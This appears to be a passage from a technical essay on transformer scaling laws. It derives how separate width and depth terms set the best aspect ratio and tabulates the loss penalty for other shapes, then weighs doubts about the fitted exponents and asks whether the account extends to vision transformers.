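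This did not explain why layers would act as an ensemble. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, attribute this behaviour to softmax. They trained small attention models to find the two labelled examples most similar to a query and average their labels. With softmax, the loss above its plateau fell roughly as 1/ℓ with depth ℓ for every kind of input they tried. Models without softmax stopped improving after one or two layers.

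Their softmax model averages ℓ predictions, one per layer. Let A be the mean squared error of a single prediction and C the mean product of the errors of two different predictions. The loss is then exactly

C + (A − C)/ℓ.

Averaging cannot remove C, the error that the layers share, but it shrinks the rest.

The parallel behaviour results partly from the design of the basic model, in which every layer reads the same unchanged examples. Peng and colleagues saw signs of similar behaviour when they relaxed this condition, but they do not claim that the mechanism operates in full language models. Depth also does not always help, since one softmax layer was enough when the task was to copy the label of the single closest example.

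### The best ratio and the flat region around it

At fixed N = 12ℓd², depth equals N/(12d²), so the part of the loss that depends on model size is

c_w/d + 12c_ℓd²/N.

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives c_w/d² = 24c_ℓd/N. Substituting N = 12ℓd² then gives

d/ℓ = c_w/(2c_ℓ).

The width and depth terms have the same exponent, so the best depth and width both grow as N^(1/3) and the best aspect ratio is constant. At that ratio, the width term is twice the depth term. Liu and Gore fitted c_w = 381 and c_ℓ = 2.98 to the Chinchilla data, which gives a best ratio of 64. For Pythia, they got 37.

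Now multiply the best width by x. To keep N fixed, the depth has to change by a factor of x^(−2), and the size part of the loss changes by a factor of

2/(3x) + x²/3.

Near x = 1 this is about 1 + (x − 1)², so small changes in width hardly matter. The aspect ratio changes by a factor of x³, so it exaggerates differences in shape. Doubling the ratio takes only 26% more width. The table uses the formula with a best aspect ratio of 64. Its last column assumes compute-optimal training, where half the reducible loss comes from model size and half from limited training.

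| Aspect ratio | Width relative to best | Rise in size part of loss | Rise in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 42% | 21% |
| 16 | 0.63 | 19% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.79 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 64 | 1 | – | – |
| 128 | 1.26 | 6% | 3% |
| 256 | 1.59 | 26% | 13% |
| 512 | 2.00 | 67% | 33% |

Liu and Gore report that ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the loss by less than 5% of the reducible loss at the compute-optimal point with the same N. The formula gives a rise of nearly 7% at 20 and 180, and keeps it below 5% only from about 24 to 157. This difference matters little in practice, because even the narrower range spans more than a factor of six.

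The change is even smaller as a share of the total loss. With the Chinchilla coefficients, a compute-optimal model with 1.5 billion parameters has a loss of about 2.36 nats, of which 0.57 is reducible. A 5% rise in the reducible part therefore raises the total by only 1.2%. This is consistent with the variation of a few percent that Kaplan and colleagues found.

The formula seems to exaggerate the penalty for extreme shapes. It predicts a gap of about 0.29 nats between Kaplan and colleagues' 6-block and 48-block models, but the measured gap was at most about 0.07. It also predicts that Dey and colleagues' 179-block model would be about 0.19 nats worse than their 32-block model, but they measured a gap of 0.04 with CompleteP. The three studies used different texts, so the coefficients may not carry over exactly, but errors of about fourfold at both extremes suggest that the real curve is flatter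 than the formula predicts.

### Why N predicts loss without causing it

In this account, N has no effect of its own. Suppose a designer starts from the best shape and multiplies N by eight:

- Doubling both width and depth cuts the size part of the loss to 50% of its original value.
- Widening alone, by a factor of 2.8, cuts it to 57%.
- Deepening alone, by a factor of eight, cuts it to 71%.

All three models have the same N. Adding more layers could cut the size-dependent part of the loss by at most a third, because the width term would remain. Among models near the best ratio of width to depth, the two rise together, so N summarises both and predicts the loss well.

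This also removes much of the apparent conflict between joint scaling and the claim that shape hardly matters. A designer who makes a model many times larger should increase both dimensions, but can choose from a wide range of ratios between them at any given size.

### Doubts about the exponents

*Neural Scaling Universality* is a position paper in which Liu and Gore present their fixed exponents as a hypothesis. Their main fits set the exponents in advance and estimate only the coefficients. When they let the exponents vary, they got 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. The fitted width exponent is about two standard errors below one. Given the uncertainty in the depth exponent alone, the best depth could grow anywhere from about N^0.27 to N^0.36.

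The available models also make it hard to separate the two terms. In the Chinchilla study, wider models are usually deeper, with depth growing roughly as d^0.67. For Pythia, Liu and Gore left out the two smallest models, so they had only six data points to fit three constants. In the Farseer family, depth and width are exactly proportional, so no fit can separate their effects. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the sum of separate terms from first principles. Gore is an author of all four papers behind this account, including the one by Peng and colleagues, so independent tests would be especially useful.

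A rival theory from Bordelon and colleagues also has separate terms for width and depth, but with exponents that depend on the data. It describes transformers without softmax that infer a linear rule from examples in their input. If the inputs always vary along the same directions, one layer is enough when there are plenty of examples. If the directions change from one set of examples to the next, extra layers help, and the best depth grows as a power of width that depends on the data, so a constant ratio of depth to width would be a special case. Peng and colleagues found that adding softmax removed the depth exponent's dependence on the data, which is evidence against applying this theory to real transformers. They did not test whether softmax does the same to the width exponent.

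Shape studies have not settled the matter because they measured conflicting growth rates for depth. Sun and colleagues estimate that depth grows as N^0.46, well above N^(1/3), and propose a different reason why shape matters. They measured how strongly a trained model's output responds to small changes in its input, and suggest that good shapes amplify errors less. Among models of equal size with at least 10 million parameters, this sensitivity correlated with loss at 0.95 or higher. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. High sensitivity could also result from poor training rather than cause high loss.

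### Do the mechanisms apply to image classifiers?

The argument for the width term applies poorly to classifiers with few classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model of width 1,024, such as ViT-L, can represent each class with a direction perpendicular to all the others. Crowding in the output layer is more plausible when ViT-G, with a width of 1,664, is trained on JFT-3B's nearly 30,000 labels. Image models may also superpose many features in their inner layers, but the measurements of language models' output matrices are not evidence that they do.

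The depth mechanism is more likely to carry over, because vision transformers are built from the same kind of blocks. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) describes groups of neighbouring layers in vision transformers that behave alike, which averaging within groups would require. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) notes that vision transformers have more similar representations across layers than comparable convolutional networks, but that their behaviour still changes with depth. Similarity alone does not show that layers are averaging, because averaging layers that all make the same error would not reduce that error.

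Nobody appears to have published a direct test of Liu and Gore's formula, which would vary width and depth independently in image classifiers and fit a separate term for each. The nearest evidence is the SoViT search, in which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted an exponent for how error falls as each dimension grows. Those exponents changed with the number of labelled images per class in the few-shot test, so a fixed exponent of one cannot hold for few-shot error in general, though it could still hold for pretraining loss. The search's rough estimate for the best depth, N^0.38, is close to the predicted N^(1/3).
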